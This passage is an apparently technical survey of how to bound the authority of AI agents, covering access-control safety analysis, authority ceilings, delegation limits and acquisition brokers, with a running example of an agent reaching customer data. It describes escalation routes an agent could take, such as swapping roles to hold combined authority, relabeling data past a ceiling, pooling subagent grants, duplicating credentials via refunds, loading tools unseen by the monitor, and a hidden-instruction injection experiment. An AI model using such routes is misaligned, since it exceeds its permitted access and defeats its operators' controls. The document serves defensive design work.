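In the cases so far, an additional right could never block another. Many organisations have rules under which it can. For example, a person who prepares paychecks may not also authorise them. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies such rules in Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), an American standard that represents a policy as a graph of users, attributes and resources. Commands in the paper can require an edge to be absent, such as the edge that makes someone an authoriser.

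A policy is safe here if no sequence of commands gives any user new access to a resource. Deciding whether a policy is safe is coNP-complete, even when each command performs only one operation and everything that could ever exist is on a finite list. The proof takes the puzzle of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, and turns it into a policy. For each point, the policy offers a choice of three edges, one per colour, and exclusion rules prevent connected points from using the same colour. A user can gain a path to the resource exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

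Tan and colleagues' algorithm first carries out every command that creates something, without checking its conditions, which produces a graph containing every edge that could ever exist. It then looks for a path in each set of edges that don't exclude each other and that can't be made larger. For m edges there can be up to 3^(m/3) of these sets. The worst case is when the edges form groups of three that exclude each other, which is common in practice. If each of 20 agents may hold only one of three roles, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, sets. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the algorithm on real policies.

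Its first step is useful on its own. If an ordinary search finds no path from A to D in the graph that ignores all conditions, then no reachable state has one. An analyst needs to consider which edges exclude each other only if the search finds a path.

For agents, even the exact search can give false assurance if the policy leaves out tokens. Suppose an agent may not hold two particular roles at once. It can take one role, use it to get a 60-minute token, give the role up and take the other. It then has the authority of both roles for up to an hour, even though it never held them at the same time.

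### The closure of the running example

When Tan and colleagues' algorithm ignores conditions, it computes an over-approximation, which may contain paths that can't occur but misses none that the model allows. The same idea works for the running example. Start with the permissions recorded at 09:00 and apply every rule whose requirements are met. Keep all the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. The final set is called the monotone closure, because the set only ever grows. This version ignores expiry and assumes that approvers agree to every request. It uses five rules:

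1. Anyone who may request a role can hold it.
2. Anyone who holds a role that may start jobs and choose an identity can get a token for that identity.
3. Anyone who may install tools can have a database client.
4. Anyone who has a database client and a token for an identity can read whatever that identity may read.
5. A subagent can have any token or tool that its parent has.

| Round | New for A | New for S |
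|---|---|---|
| 1 | "release" (rule 1), database client (rule 3) | |
| 2 | Token for P (rule 2) | Database client (rule 5) |
| 3 | Can read D (rule 4) | Token for P (rule 5) |
| 4 | | Can read D (rule 4) |
| 5 | Nothing | Nothing |

A must acquire the role, the token and the client to reach D. A's route does not include S, so a ban on subagents would not keep A away from D. The company could close the route by revoking the right of "release" to choose P, A's right to request the role, or P's right to read D. Removing A's right to install tools would also work, but only if A has no other way to get a database client.

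The closure reveals A's route at 09:00, as an eligibility edge would, and also covers S. It can't reproduce the figure of 80 minutes because it doesn't represent time. This doesn't matter when asking whether A could ever read D, since A can request the role again after it ends.

The table has only one subagent, S, although A might start thousands and each of those might start more. One is enough if S stands for all of them and holds every right that any of them could have, because S can then take every step that a real subagent could take. If the closure doesn't give S a particular right, no real subagent can ever get it.

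This shortcut depends on two conditions. First, the rules must test only whether rights are present. If a rule required a right to be absent, S might fail the test because it holds that right, and the analysis would miss a path that a real subagent could use. The analyst would have to drop that requirement, as Tan and colleagues do when they build their graph. Second, the rules must not require two different subagents, such as one to make a request and another to approve it, unless the analysis lets S act as both.

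Even if both conditions hold, the shortcut can overestimate what subagents can do. It is exact only if one real subagent could hold everything that S holds. That is true in the example, because A can give the same subagent both the token and the client. If the company gave each subagent either network access or passwords but never both, S would still have both, and the closure would include steps that no single subagent could take.

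The shortcut works for any system in Harrison and colleagues' model. It ignores all deletions and lets one subject stand for everything that commands create. The matrix then has a fixed size, so the closure must stop growing. The exact problem is undecidable, but this approximation always produces an answer, though it may be a poor one. In the matrix that encodes a Turing machine, the single new subject would hold the symbols of many cells at once, and the closure could show the final state as reachable for machines that never enter it.

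### Whether undecidability rules out checking agents

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security for language-model agents, argues that neither fixed nor context-dependent permissions can give sufficient guarantees. It offers a proof for each case.

In their 1976 theorem, Harrison and colleagues consider what the rules allow, leaving out the programs' behaviour. Shi and colleagues instead take a fixed set of permissions and ask whether an agent will ever generate a sequence of actions that violates it. Suppose a verifier could answer this correctly for every agent. For any Turing machine and input, one could write an agent with instructions to simulate the machine on that input and to delete the root directory, which is forbidden, if and only if the machine halts. The verifier's answer would reveal whether the machine halts. No algorithm can determine this for every machine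 and input, so the verifier can't exist.

The proof assumes an agent that can simulate any Turing machine without error. According to research cited by Shi and colleagues, agents with external memory can do this in principle. A real agent has limited storage and may make mistakes in a long simulation, but these limits do not help the defender much, because a question about a finite system can still take far too long to answer.

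More importantly, the theorem rules out only a verifier that is right about every agent. A verifier that may return "possibly unsafe" can ignore the agent's instructions and compute the closure of its rights, meaning every right it could come to hold. If the right to delete the root directory is not in the closure, the agent can't delete it, whether or not the machine halts. If the right is in the closure, the verifier returns "possibly unsafe" either way. It will sometimes flag a harmless agent, but it won't classify a dangerous one as safe if its model of the rules is complete.

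The theorem doesn't rule out a monitor either. A monitor can compare each requested action with the list of permissions and refuse a request to delete the root directory, without having to predict whether the request will ever come. The agent may still generate the forbidden request, so it can fail the test as Shi and colleagues define it. But the directory won't be deleted this way as long as every such request passes through the monitor.

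One part of the proof about context is that a check on the next action can miss what that action prepares. An agent might list the files in a directory, which looks harmless, and then delete them. To foresee this, the check would have to predict everything the agent will do, which leads back to the halting problem. However, the monitor can still block the deletion when the agent requests it. The argument is stronger when each step is permitted and only the combination does harm. In that case, a monitor could compute the closure before it allows each new grant.

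The other part concerns filters that try to separate a user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a document. Shi and colleagues apply Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. They conclude that no filter can always tell whether an input makes an agent depart from its intended behaviour. The proof does not define "intended", and it works only if the input acts as a program that the agent runs. Even if one accepts the proof, it rules out only a perfect filter, and a monitor can refuse a forbidden action without identifying whose instruction led to it.

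Shi and colleagues have a better argument that does not depend on undecidability. An agent with permission to read email could use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password reset links. Both uses require the same permission, so no analysis of permissions can distinguish them. Shi and colleagues propose estimating how far the agent's current beliefs and intentions deserve trust, dividing this by the risk of the action, and allowing the action only if the result is high enough. This is itself a runtime decision, so if their proofs ruled out all such decisions, they would also rule out this remedy.

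### The price of over-approximation

An over-approximation reports paths that no agent will ever take. Like eligibility edges, the closure does not account for refusals. If 40 agents may request "release" and the approver accepts only the two that publish software, 38 of the 40 reported paths to D are false. If an agent can hold one right only in the morning and another only in the afternoon, the closure still reports a path that needs both at once. Exclusive roles and merged subagents add more false paths. An analyst has to investigate every reported path.

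Li and colleagues suggest combining two methods that make opposite errors. In the running example, a program could search for a sequence of steps from A to D and check each one it finds against the approval rules and expiry times. Any sequence that passes is a real path, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. The closure would settle some of the remaining cases by showing that no path exists. Others would remain undecided, and Li and colleagues leave how well such combinations work to future research.

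It is also unknown how many false paths a company would have to deal with, since the research on the safety problem described here is theoretical and does not measure the rate in real organisations. The rate matters because the obvious response to a reported path is to remove a right. Some designs even take away the agent's power to change rights at all, which leaves far fewer paths to report. But if the company stopped all 40 agents from requesting "release", the two that publish software could no longer do their jobs.

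## The case for a fixed ceiling that later grants cannot exceed

A company can limit its agents' authority without predicting what they will acquire. It chooses a limit and restricts the rules for acquiring authority so that no permitted sequence of steps can exceed it, whichever roles A requests and however many subagents A starts. Some designs remove every operation with which an agent could change the record of rights. Others let agents gain authority and pass it on, but only up to a ceiling, which someone sets in advance and no later grant may exceed.

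### Agents that cannot change the rules

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an exchange in which companies share trade documents under negotiated agreements. A policy in each agreement specifies which fields of a document the other company's agents may read, and for what purpose. Agents may draft policies, but a policy is not binding until someone publishes it, and agents have no operation for publishing.

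Call the published policies, together with the registry of terms they refer to, M. The argument has four conditions:

1. Publishing is not among the agent's available actions.
2. The publishing service demands an approval record from a separate approval service.
3. No sequence of agent actions, however long, produces such a record.
4. Every agreement uses the policy that the data's provider has stored at that moment, never text that the agent supplied.

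Under these conditions, M stays the same whatever the agent does, and every right the agent holds was in M when the agent received it. So although the safety problem is undecidable in general, here it follows immediately that the agent can never acquire a right that M doesn't grant. Lee and Lee call the result shallow by design, since it comes from removing an operation rather than from clever analysis. It does fix the snapshot's main weakness, because a copy of M stays accurate until a person publishes a change.

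The first three conditions depend on how the services are built, and no experiment tests them against attack. To test the fourth, Lee and Lee ran twelve negotiations on existing exchange software. In some of them, the requesting side tried to widen its own permission. All three negotiations that ended in an agreement produced the provider's stored policy. But after the provider widened that policy, a request that quoted the old offer received the wider policy.

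The running example doesn't meet these conditions. When A starts a job as P, the command adds a new right to A's row. To fix this, the company could remove the command or treat the token as something its policy had always granted. In the second case the proof doesn't protect D, because a fixed policy can still grant too much. The third condition also fails if a program approves every request for "release", since A can then produce an approval just by asking.

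### What an agent can get a person to approve

Lee and Lee stress that their result covers authorization, not influence. An agent that can't approve a policy can still write the text that a tired or careless person approves. To gauge this risk, they made 90 single edits to a sample agreement and checked each against 344,512 possible requests. If published without review, 75 of the edits would have changed who may read what, or weakened a duty such as hiding names before release. They built the edits to be harmful, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents would draft such changes.

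Six of the edits moved a field, such as the name of a shipment's recipient, into a less sensitive class without changing the policy's text. Each move opened the field to between 64 and 80 kinds of request that the policy had refused. A filter that compared only policy texts let all six through. A filter that also flagged every change of class sent all six to two human reviewers, but nobody has measured whether reviewers would notice the danger in a change that looks like a corrected label.

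Relabeling also gets around a ceiling. If a rule keeps agents away from "customer data" and someone accepts A's suggestion to relabel D as "test data", the unchanged rule no longer covers D.

### A ceiling in the running example

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, let an agent's authority rise and fall during a task. The user's grant fixes a ceiling, which is a set of permitted effects, and a smaller set that is active at the start. Whenever the system proposes a new active set, a monitor outside the agent's control applies one rule:

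new active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The active set of permissions may shrink at any time. It may grow only if evidence named in the grant supports the addition, and any proposed permission outside the ceiling is removed. Only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling.

Suppose the company gives A the ceiling "no identity that can read D". At 09:20 A still receives "release", which it may need for other jobs. At 09:40 it asks to run a job as P, and the build service refuses because P can read D, whatever role A holds. A can still run the job under the default identity. The database client it installs at 09:42 has no token to use, and S receives none. Neither A nor S can reach D at any point, and the company didn't need to foresee the role request to prevent it.

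If the ceiling names P and an administrator gives another identity the right to read D at 09:30, A can avoid the ceiling by running its job under that identity. A ceiling that describes what an identity can do also covers that second identity, but the build service must then search a current graph at 09:40 to work out what each identity can reach. The search misses anything the graph leaves out.

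Companies often want to give an agent more authority once it has a good record. Zhang and Zhang accept this under a fixed ceiling, but they warn against treating the record as protection. If an agent earns wider access by passing tests, it can also pass them while following an attacker's instructions. They describe the worst case as a closure of the initial authority, in which each round adds whatever the agent could unlock with evidence it can already produce. If the agent can produce all the evidence itself, the closure reaches the ceiling. It is certain to stop short only if the remaining steps need something the agent can't supply, such as a person's signature.

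### Passing on authority only in narrower form

A ceiling on A is of little use if A's subagents can exceed it. The usual remedy is attenuation, which means that an agent may pass on authority only in equal or narrower form. This requires a definition of "narrower". Zhang and Zhang describe a grant, which they call a lease, by its goal g, the phase of the task p, a set of resources R, a set of effect types E and a number of permitted actions n. For two leases under the same original grant, L′ ≤ L holds when

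g′ refines g, p′ refines p, R′ ⊆ R, E′ ⊆ E and n′ ≤ n.

All five parts must hold. A lease that covers one more file but allows fewer actions is therefore not narrower, and an agent may not create it for a subagent.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) instead compares each grant's purposes, data labels, operations, destinations and depth. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may send results to the user and to internal systems. It can create a formatting subagent that sends results only to the user, but the system refuses a subagent grant that adds an outside web address. Depth must fall with each delegation, and a grant of depth zero can't create another, so every chain ends.

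*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) also requires a child's grant to end no later than its parent's. If A's token in the original example had counted as a child of its role, both would have ended at 09:50, and D would have been reachable for 30 minutes instead of 80.

Attenuation at every handover is not yet standard practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes it as a design intuition that a few early sources share, not a settled consensus.

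### Why a chain of delegations stays within its root

The scope of a lease is the set of effects whose type is in E and whose resources are all in R. If L′ ≤ L, then Scope(L′) ⊆ Scope(L), because the E and R of L′ are subsets of those of L.

Now take any lease in use. It may be a ceiling that the user issued, which makes it a root. Otherwise it is either an active lease that the monitor has cut to fit its ceiling, or a child of another lease. In both of those cases it is no wider than the lease above it. Chains of delegation are finite, so following them upwards from Lₖ eventually leads to a root L₀:

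Lₖ ≤ Lₖ₋₁ ≤ … ≤ L₀, and therefore Scope(Lₖ) ⊆ Scope(L₀).

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves the same step for skills that call other skills, by induction on the length of the chain.

Zhang and Zhang then use a second induction, on the number of actions. Before the first action there are no effects. If the effects so far lie within the users' ceilings, the next action's effects do too, because it runs under a single lease whose scope lies within that of its root. The combined effects therefore stay within the union of the ceilings that users issued, however many tools and subagents appear.

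The proof assumes that:

- each action relies on exactly one lease, so that nobody can combine two leases to justify it;
- every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor allowed (complete mediation);
- the monitor's picture of what the agent could do leaves nothing out;
- the monitor allows an action only if its checks succeed;
- every child lease is no wider than its parent, and chains are finite;
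- the agent can't alter the monitor or its records.

Zhang and Zhang show how the bound fails without the third assumption. An agent's software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs a permitted local test whose output goes to an outside server. The monitor allows the test because it checks against the old list of tools, and each run sends out more data.

In the running example, a rule that covered only subagents would not have changed the outcome. S received no more authority than A already had, so the handover at 09:45 was proper attenuation. The excess authority came at 09:40, when the build service gave A a token for P. The ceiling protects D only if that token also counts as a descendant of the task's original grant.

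### What a request may cause

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, treats such acquisitions as part of one chain. A request starts with a set C₀ of operations on particular resources. Every later step needs verifiable evidence of which step caused it, and its own set may not be larger than that step's:

Cₙ ⊆ Cₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ C₀.

Gallo calls this origin-bounded authority. Programs along the chain may hold other rights, but they must not use them for this request. If A's task starts at 09:00 without the right to read D, the build service must not provide that right by running jobs as P. The grant of "release" at 09:20 doesn't help A either, unless the company treats it as the start of a new chain.

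A check that looks only at the token can't enforce this. The token for P carries the same rights whether a scheduled release or A's task presents it, and Gallo proves that any rule based only on the credential and the requested operation must treat both uses alike. To tell them apart, the check must also use information about what caused each request.

The model is meant to exclude the confused deputy, a program that misuses its own rights when prompted by a caller who lacks them. In the classic case, a compiler may write to a system directory because it keeps usage statistics there. A user names the billing file in that directory as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites it. Gallo distinguishes this from two legitimate uses of a program's own rights. When the compiler writes its statistics, it acts for itself and starts its own chain. When a payment service moves money,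 it acts for a customer who may cause the payment but has no direct access to the bank's systems. C₀ therefore includes whatever the requester may cause, even what it can't do directly. The compiler's user was not entitled to cause a write to the billing file, so that write is a misuse.

This also covers Alice's willingness to write for Bob, since her write belongs to Bob's chain and Bob was never entitled to cause it.

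The model has a gap because it doesn't determine when a program may start a new chain with its own rights. Suppose build service B backs up D every night as P. If A can get B to treat A's job as part of the backup, the job starts with B's rights, and no step in the chain expands them. Gallo leaves it to the enforcement system to distinguish A's job from the backup.

### One ceiling for many tasks

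A ceiling has to allow everything the agent will legitimately do. If A moves customer records to a new server once a quarter, a permanent ceiling must include D, so it doesn't protect D on any other day. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a high ceiling weakens their result and a low one interrupts useful work, and they offer no general method for setting the ceiling.

The obvious reply is to set a new ceiling for each task. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested this on agents that repair software. Before the agents open any file, a language model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The system checks this prediction and freezes it as the task's ceiling. One agent coordinates the repair, a second runs the tests, a third edits the source and a fourth checks the result. Bouras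 and colleagues hid instructions in the project for an action that the repair didn't need, and compared four arrangements over 75 runs each:

| Arrangement | Hidden instruction carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One task ceiling shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| Task ceiling narrowed for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

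The shared ceiling failed often because it still allowed each agent more than it needed. Some agent has to edit the source, so a shared ceiling lets every agent edit it, including the one that runs the tests and reads the attacker's text in their output. With narrower grants, the model still attempted the hidden action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the check stopped nearly all of these attempts. The task's ceiling allowed the three attacks that succeeded.

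The narrower grants made the runs slower, partly because the model often repeated a request after a refusal. In two runs the repair failed because the predicted ceiling didn't include permission to edit the source. The test covered five small Python projects and one model, so it gives stronger evidence that a shared ceiling is loose than that a narrow one would work as well on long tasks, where the necessary permissions are harder to predict.

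### Branches that pool their grants

Attenuation compares each child only with its parent, so it doesn't limit what two children can do together. Suppose A's ceiling allows both a token for P and a database client, and A gives the token to one subagent and the client to another. Each grant is narrower than A's. If the first subagent sends the token to the second, the second can read D. The chain bound still holds, since A's own ceiling covered both items, but the subagents' authority is no longer separate.

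The problem is worse if the two agents work for different people, because what they can do together is then limited only by the union of their two ceilings, and perhaps nobody approved that combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither could reach alone. The smallest case needs three capabilities, two of which together provide the third.

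Zhang and Zhang's rule of one lease per action blocks some pooling, such as a database query that needs two leases, but it doesn't help when each action is allowed on its own. For example, one subagent might have a lease to read customer records and another a lease to send email outside the company. If the first passes the records to the second, which emails them out, both stay within their leases and the records still leave the company. Zhang and Zhang say that their theorem covers individual effects, not the flow of information between them. Lee and Lee leave the same problem open in their design, where a parent can paste what it has read into a subagent's instructions.

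Limiting each grant separately does not limit the total. If agent A may read 100 records and starts ten subagents with a limit of 100 each, no grant exceeds A's own limit, yet together the subagents can read 1,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the combined budgets of subagents running at the same time not exceed their parent's remaining budget.

For other combinations, defenders of ceilings propose limits on what agents may hold or do together. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) attaches a list of forbidden combinations to each grant, and later handovers can add to the list but never remove anything from it. Someone has to list the dangerous combinations beforehand.

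Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, needs no such list. When two branches meet, the next step may use only authority that both of them carry:

C(next step) ⊆ C(branch 1) ∩ C(branch 2).

If one branch may only read D and the other may only send email, the intersection of their permissions is empty, so the system refuses to send a message based on the records. This works only if the system tracks that the text came from the first branch, and a note left in a shared file could escape that tracking.

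The rule also blocks harmless cooperation. A subagent that may only publish release notes couldn't publish any that drew on the work of a second subagent that may only read source code. Someone would have to authorise the combination separately, and agents combine each other's results all the time. Gallo provides proofs but no measurements, so it is unknown how many of these authorisations a company would have to handle, or how carefully people would examine them.

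## The case for a decision each time an agent acquires something

A ceiling protects D only if some component applies it when A obtains something new. With the ceiling in place, the build service could refuse the job at 09:40 because A's request named P and the service could work out what P may read. For other requests, less can be known before delivery because the provider chooses part of what it delivers. Zhu and Wang therefore treat acquisition as a separate access-control event. In their design, an agent that has permission to request a resource needs a second decision before it may use what arrives. A program outside the agent makes that decision after inspecting the result.

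### What a valid purchase leaves open

Some companies already sell directly to agents. In April, Cloudflare (2026), which runs hosting and network services, announced that agents can open accounts and start paid subscriptions on behalf of their users. Cloudflare says the agent also receives an API token that lets it deploy code right away.

Such a purchase may have to pass several checks. A payment protocol can confirm that the user approved the order, and a budget monitor can confirm that the price is low enough. OAuth, a standard for delegating access to online services, can confirm that the agent may call the provider. Zhu and Wang describe three cases in which checks of this kind succeed and the agent still gets too much authority:

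- A task may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment, order and delivery receipt are all valid, but the machine comes with an administrator credential that can affect external networks.
- A task may have one active worker. The agent enrols four free workers under four different names. It spends nothing, so the budget monitor has nothing to object to.
- A task may hold one credential at a time. The agent buys one, gets a refund and buys another. The refund restored the money, but nobody destroyed the first credential, so the agent now has two.

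Better transaction checks can't solve the first case. Let z be all the information a monitor has about the transaction, including the caller, the amount, the order and the receipt. Suppose the provider could respond to the same z with either a narrow credential or an administrator credential. Any rule that depends only on z must accept both or refuse both. To accept only the narrow one, the monitor must either inspect what arrived or have a reliable upper limit on what the provider could deliver.

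In the running example, the company controls P's rights, so before the job starts it can work out the most that a token for P could do. Inspection after delivery is more useful when the provider fills in details that the request left open, such as a default identity.

### Launching a machine and giving it an identity

Cloud providers already require a separate permission to give a machine an identity. AWS calls this permission PassRole and explains the need for it with the example of a user who isn't allowed to use its storage service. If she could pass a role with storage access to another service, that service could carry out storage operations for her. AWS therefore advises administrators to let users pass only roles that grant no more permissions than the users already have. Users also need the right permissions to attach a role to an existing machine or replace its role, according to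 AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance*.

Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* describes the same division between creating a resource and attaching an identity to it. Some Google services used to skip the check for attaching an identity. Google Cloud acknowledges that users of those services might have gained "elevated, non-obvious permissions" as a result.

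In the running example, the right to choose P as a job identity corresponds to PassRole. The role "release" has that right, so a check of this kind would have allowed the job at 09:40. The arrangement goes against AWS's advice, because P can read D and A cannot, but PassRole doesn't enforce that advice. It checks whether a user may pass a role, not whether the role has rights the user lacks. One of AWS's sample policies lets a user pass any role whose name starts with a certain prefix, so the user can also pass any powerful role that an administrator later creates with that prefix.

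PassRole also leaves gaps over time, because for most services a user passes the role once, during setup, and programs on the machine can then obtain credentials whenever they need them. With AWS's automatic scaling service, a user who doesn't specify a role gets a default one and needs no PassRole permission. AWS doesn't log PassRole events, because PassRole is a permission, not an operation, so investigators have to look for the role in the log entry for the resource that received it.

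Zhu and Wang keep these controls, treat the resulting decisions as evidence, and add limits that apply across providers. PassRole can determine whether A may give a machine a particular role, but not how many such machines A may have or whether A may use one while holding a token from another company.

### From the request to a usable token

Zhu and Wang divide an acquisition into six stages, which a broker outside the agent's control carries out. The agent never receives the raw credential. If the broker admits the resource, the agent gets a handle, a reference it can use to ask the broker to act with that resource. The table shows what happens to the 09:40 token at each stage, assuming again that A's ceiling excludes any identity that can read D.

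| Stage | What the broker does | The token for P |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Checks the request against the agent's grant and records what it expects to receive | A asks for a job as P and a token |
| Reserve | Sets aside what the acquisition will use up, such as money or quota | The broker reserves one job from the team's quota |
| Dispatch | Saves the request and sends it to the provider | The request goes to build service B |
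| Quarantine | Stores the result in a vault that the agent can't open | B returns the token, which goes into the vault |
| Resolve | Finds out from the provider what the result can do | The token carries P's rights, including the right to read D |
| Activate | Checks the result together with everything already active, then admits or refuses it | The ceiling excludes D, so A gets no handle |

A can still install the database client at 09:42, but it has no token to use with the client or to give S at 09:45. The broker ignores the installation because Zhu and Wang's model leaves out ordinary tools. The limit must therefore cover the token itself. A rule that allowed the token as long as A had no database client would stop protecting D two minutes later, when A installed the client.

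Saving the request before sending it protects against crashes. Each request carries a fixed key, so if the broker restarts and sends the request again, the provider can recognise it as the same order. If the provider doesn't respond, the broker doesn't treat the order as failed. A result that arrives late goes into quarantine like any other.

To resolve a result, the broker checks the provider's current records instead of the product description. It looks up the resource's roles, network access and data, and whether the agent could copy the credential or pass it on. If the broker can't determine one of these properties, it must assume the broadest value that the evidence allows. If the evidence sets no limit, the resource stays in quarantine.

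An administrator could widen P's rights between inspection and activation, so the broker queries the provider again at activation and repeats its checks within a single database transaction. It also keeps separate records of payment, delivery and authority, because the company may have paid for a resource that the agent still can't use, and a refunded purchase may still have a working credential. That credential counts towards the agent's limit until there is authoritative evidence that nobody can use it any more.

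Holding back the token isn't enough if the job has already run. The job acts as P, so if A wrote its script, the job could read D and copy the records into a log before the broker inspects anything. The job is also an acquired resource, so it needs its own quarantine. For cloud machines, Zhu and Wang require the broker to create the machine switched off or unreachable, or to keep access to it behind a gateway. Build service B would need a similar way to hold a new job until the broker approves it. Without one, the broker should refuse the request at the first stage, which it can do here because the request names P.

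Quarantine is also impossible if the provider sends a raw credential straight to the agent. Zhu and Wang exclude such providers from their guarantee. A token like the one Cloudflare issues would have to go to the broker instead.

### Limits on what an agent holds at once

At activation, the broker checks the new resource against a ceiling on everything active at the same time. Let H be the graph of all active resources, including who controls them and how they were obtained. The safety predicate Φ(H) is true if the company allows that arrangement. Zhu and Wang require Φ to be downward closed:

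if Φ(H₂) is true and H₁ ≼ H₂, then Φ(H₁) is true.

Here H₁ ≼ H₂ means that H₁ can be produced from H₂ purely by taking things away, for example by removing a resource, narrowing its rights or shortening its lifetime. Taking something away from an allowed graph always leaves an allowed graph, and the empty graph must also be allowed.

The limit must be downward closed, which means that losing a resource through expiry or revocation can never violate it, and adding resources to a forbidden set can't make that set acceptable. "At most one active worker" meets this condition, but "Any agent that can read D must also have a logging tool" doesn't, because an agent that can read D would violate it by losing the logging tool.

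Separate lists of allowed items can't express every limit of this kind. Suppose a company permits an agent to read customer data or publish outside the company, but not both. A list of allowed rights must include both, since each is acceptable alone. An agent that acquires them one after the other passes the list check each time and ends up with the forbidden pair. The predicate catches the pair because it examines the whole graph:

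Φ(H) is false if H contains both the right to read customer data and the right to publish.

The previous section described two subagents, one with permission to read customer records and one with permission to send email outside the company. If both permissions count as A's, the broker would allow whichever came first and refuse the other. But the rule covers only permissions that are active at the same time. An agent could read the records, keep a copy, give up its access and then acquire the right to publish.

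An agent might also try to get round a limit by obtaining a second grant. If each grant allows one worker and the broker counts them separately, two grants allow two workers. Zhu and Wang avoid this by pooling all current grants that belong to the same authority domain ρ:

ρ = (issuer, controlling party, policy version).

The grant's identifier isn't part of ρ, so a new identifier doesn't start a new count. If Φ₁ to Φₙ are the predicates of all the current grants in the domain, the pooled graph H must satisfy every one of them:

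Safe(H) = Φ₁(H) ∧ Φ₂(H) ∧ … ∧ Φₙ(H).

While the first grant is in force, a second grant can add a restriction but can't provide a new allowance. The broker also replaces each alias with the party that controls it, so the four free workers count as four workers under one party.

The pooling covers only agents in the same domain. Two agents controlled by different parties belong to different domains. If one held the right to read customer data and the other held the right to publish, neither domain's graph would contain the forbidden pair.

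### Eight properties and their assumptions

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties. Most of the work is showing that six conditions hold at the start and that every permitted step preserves them.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quarantine non-authority | Paying for, receiving or inspecting a resource doesn't make it usable |
| Backed activation | Every usable resource traces back to exactly one current grant |
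| Non-amplification | Everything active in a domain satisfies that domain's joint limit |
| Split non-evasion | Splitting an acquisition among orders, aliases, grants or subagents in one domain doesn't evade the limit |
| At-most-once activation | Crashes and retries can't turn one delivered resource into two usable ones |
| Refund non-resurrection | A refund alone doesn't make room for another resource |
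| Epoch non-inheritance | Old approvals can't authorise new actions after a relevant policy, identity or grant changes |
| Resource-to-effect confinement | Every accepted action falls within the rights of a currently valid resource |

The proof about splitting shows why downward closure matters. Suppose an agent divides a forbidden set of resources into several orders, and all of them become active. Just before the last one did, the others were already active. The broker would have checked a graph that contained the entire forbidden set, perhaps along with other resources. Since adding resources can't make a forbidden set acceptable, the broker would have refused the last order. (This assumes that no grant changes and nothing becomes inactive in the meantime. If something does, the broker evaluates the new graph.)

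Other properties follow almost directly from the definitions. For instance, a refund changes only the payment side of the records in this model, so it can't affect which resources are active. Whether these properties hold in a real system depends on the eleven assumptions behind them. One is complete mediation, which here covers acquisitions as well as actions. Another limits the model to registered types of acquisition for which every check terminates. Zhu and Wang use this limit to avoid the undecidability of the general safety problem.

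The assumption about inspection is especially demanding. The broker must identify everything a resource has or allows that matters to the policy, or else overestimate what it can't determine. For the 09:40 token, it needs to know everything P can do. If P can read a backup of D and the provider's records don't list that access, the broker might admit a token that gives A the customer records. The proofs would still be correct, but they wouldn't apply to this case because their assumption about inspection would be false.

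The broker must also recognise when several names belong to the same party. If the four workers use four email addresses, the broker needs reliable evidence of who controls them. Zhu and Wang's design refuses ambiguous cases, which protects the limit but could turn away workers that belong to different parties.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang, of the company Accentrust, tested a reference implementation on 60 scripted event sequences, which they call traces. The traces cover five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. Each kind has four benign traces and eight unsafe ones, in which, for example, a resource comes with more rights than the agent ordered or an order is split among aliases.

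The implementation accepted all 20 benign traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones: 25 at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 when the agent tried to use the resource. A rejection counted only if it happened at the expected stage with the expected error code.

Zhu and Wang also ran six simpler checks, including one that looks only at the price and one that looks only at the OAuth scope. Each accepted all 60 traces, including the 40 unsafe ones, because Zhu and Wang built every trace to satisfy those checks. The result illustrates the gap they describe, and they don't present it as a failure rate for real payment or authorization systems.

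A separately written checker examined the event logs and agreed with the implementation on all 60 traces and on 40 others that covered finer details. It also rejected all 89 logs that Zhu and Wang had altered. In 74 of these, they changed one field of a permit or receipt and recalculated the log's digests to hide the change, so the checker had to detect it from inconsistencies between records. The checker couldn't detect an acquisition that was never logged.

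The test closest to real use involved Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Zhu and Wang took the components that send tool calls from OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, two coding agents. They ran nine cases with each, for a total of 18:

| Cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benign request | 2 | Container started and finished normally |
| Unregistered tool, missing context or altered request | 6 | Rejected before the broker created a container |
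| Missing permit, changed action, outdated policy or changed container settings | 8 | Container created but never started |
| Reuse of a permit | 2 | First start allowed, second refused |

None of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised request to start a container. The test shows that a broker can create a real resource, hold it for inspection and then start it. But no language model chose the calls and no outside provider took part, so the test didn't show how the broker would handle an agent trying to bypass it.

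Zhu and Wang chose the rules, the unsafe traces and the expected results. Perfect scores show that the software follows the rules in those cases, but not how often it would miss an attack or block legitimate work in a real company. Even if the 40 unsafe traces had been a random sample of attacks, zero misses would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence. For the 20 benign traces, the corresponding limit on wrongful refusals would be about 14%. The traces weren't a random sample, so even these limits don't apply to real use. Zhu and Wang base their general claims on the proofs rather than the tests.

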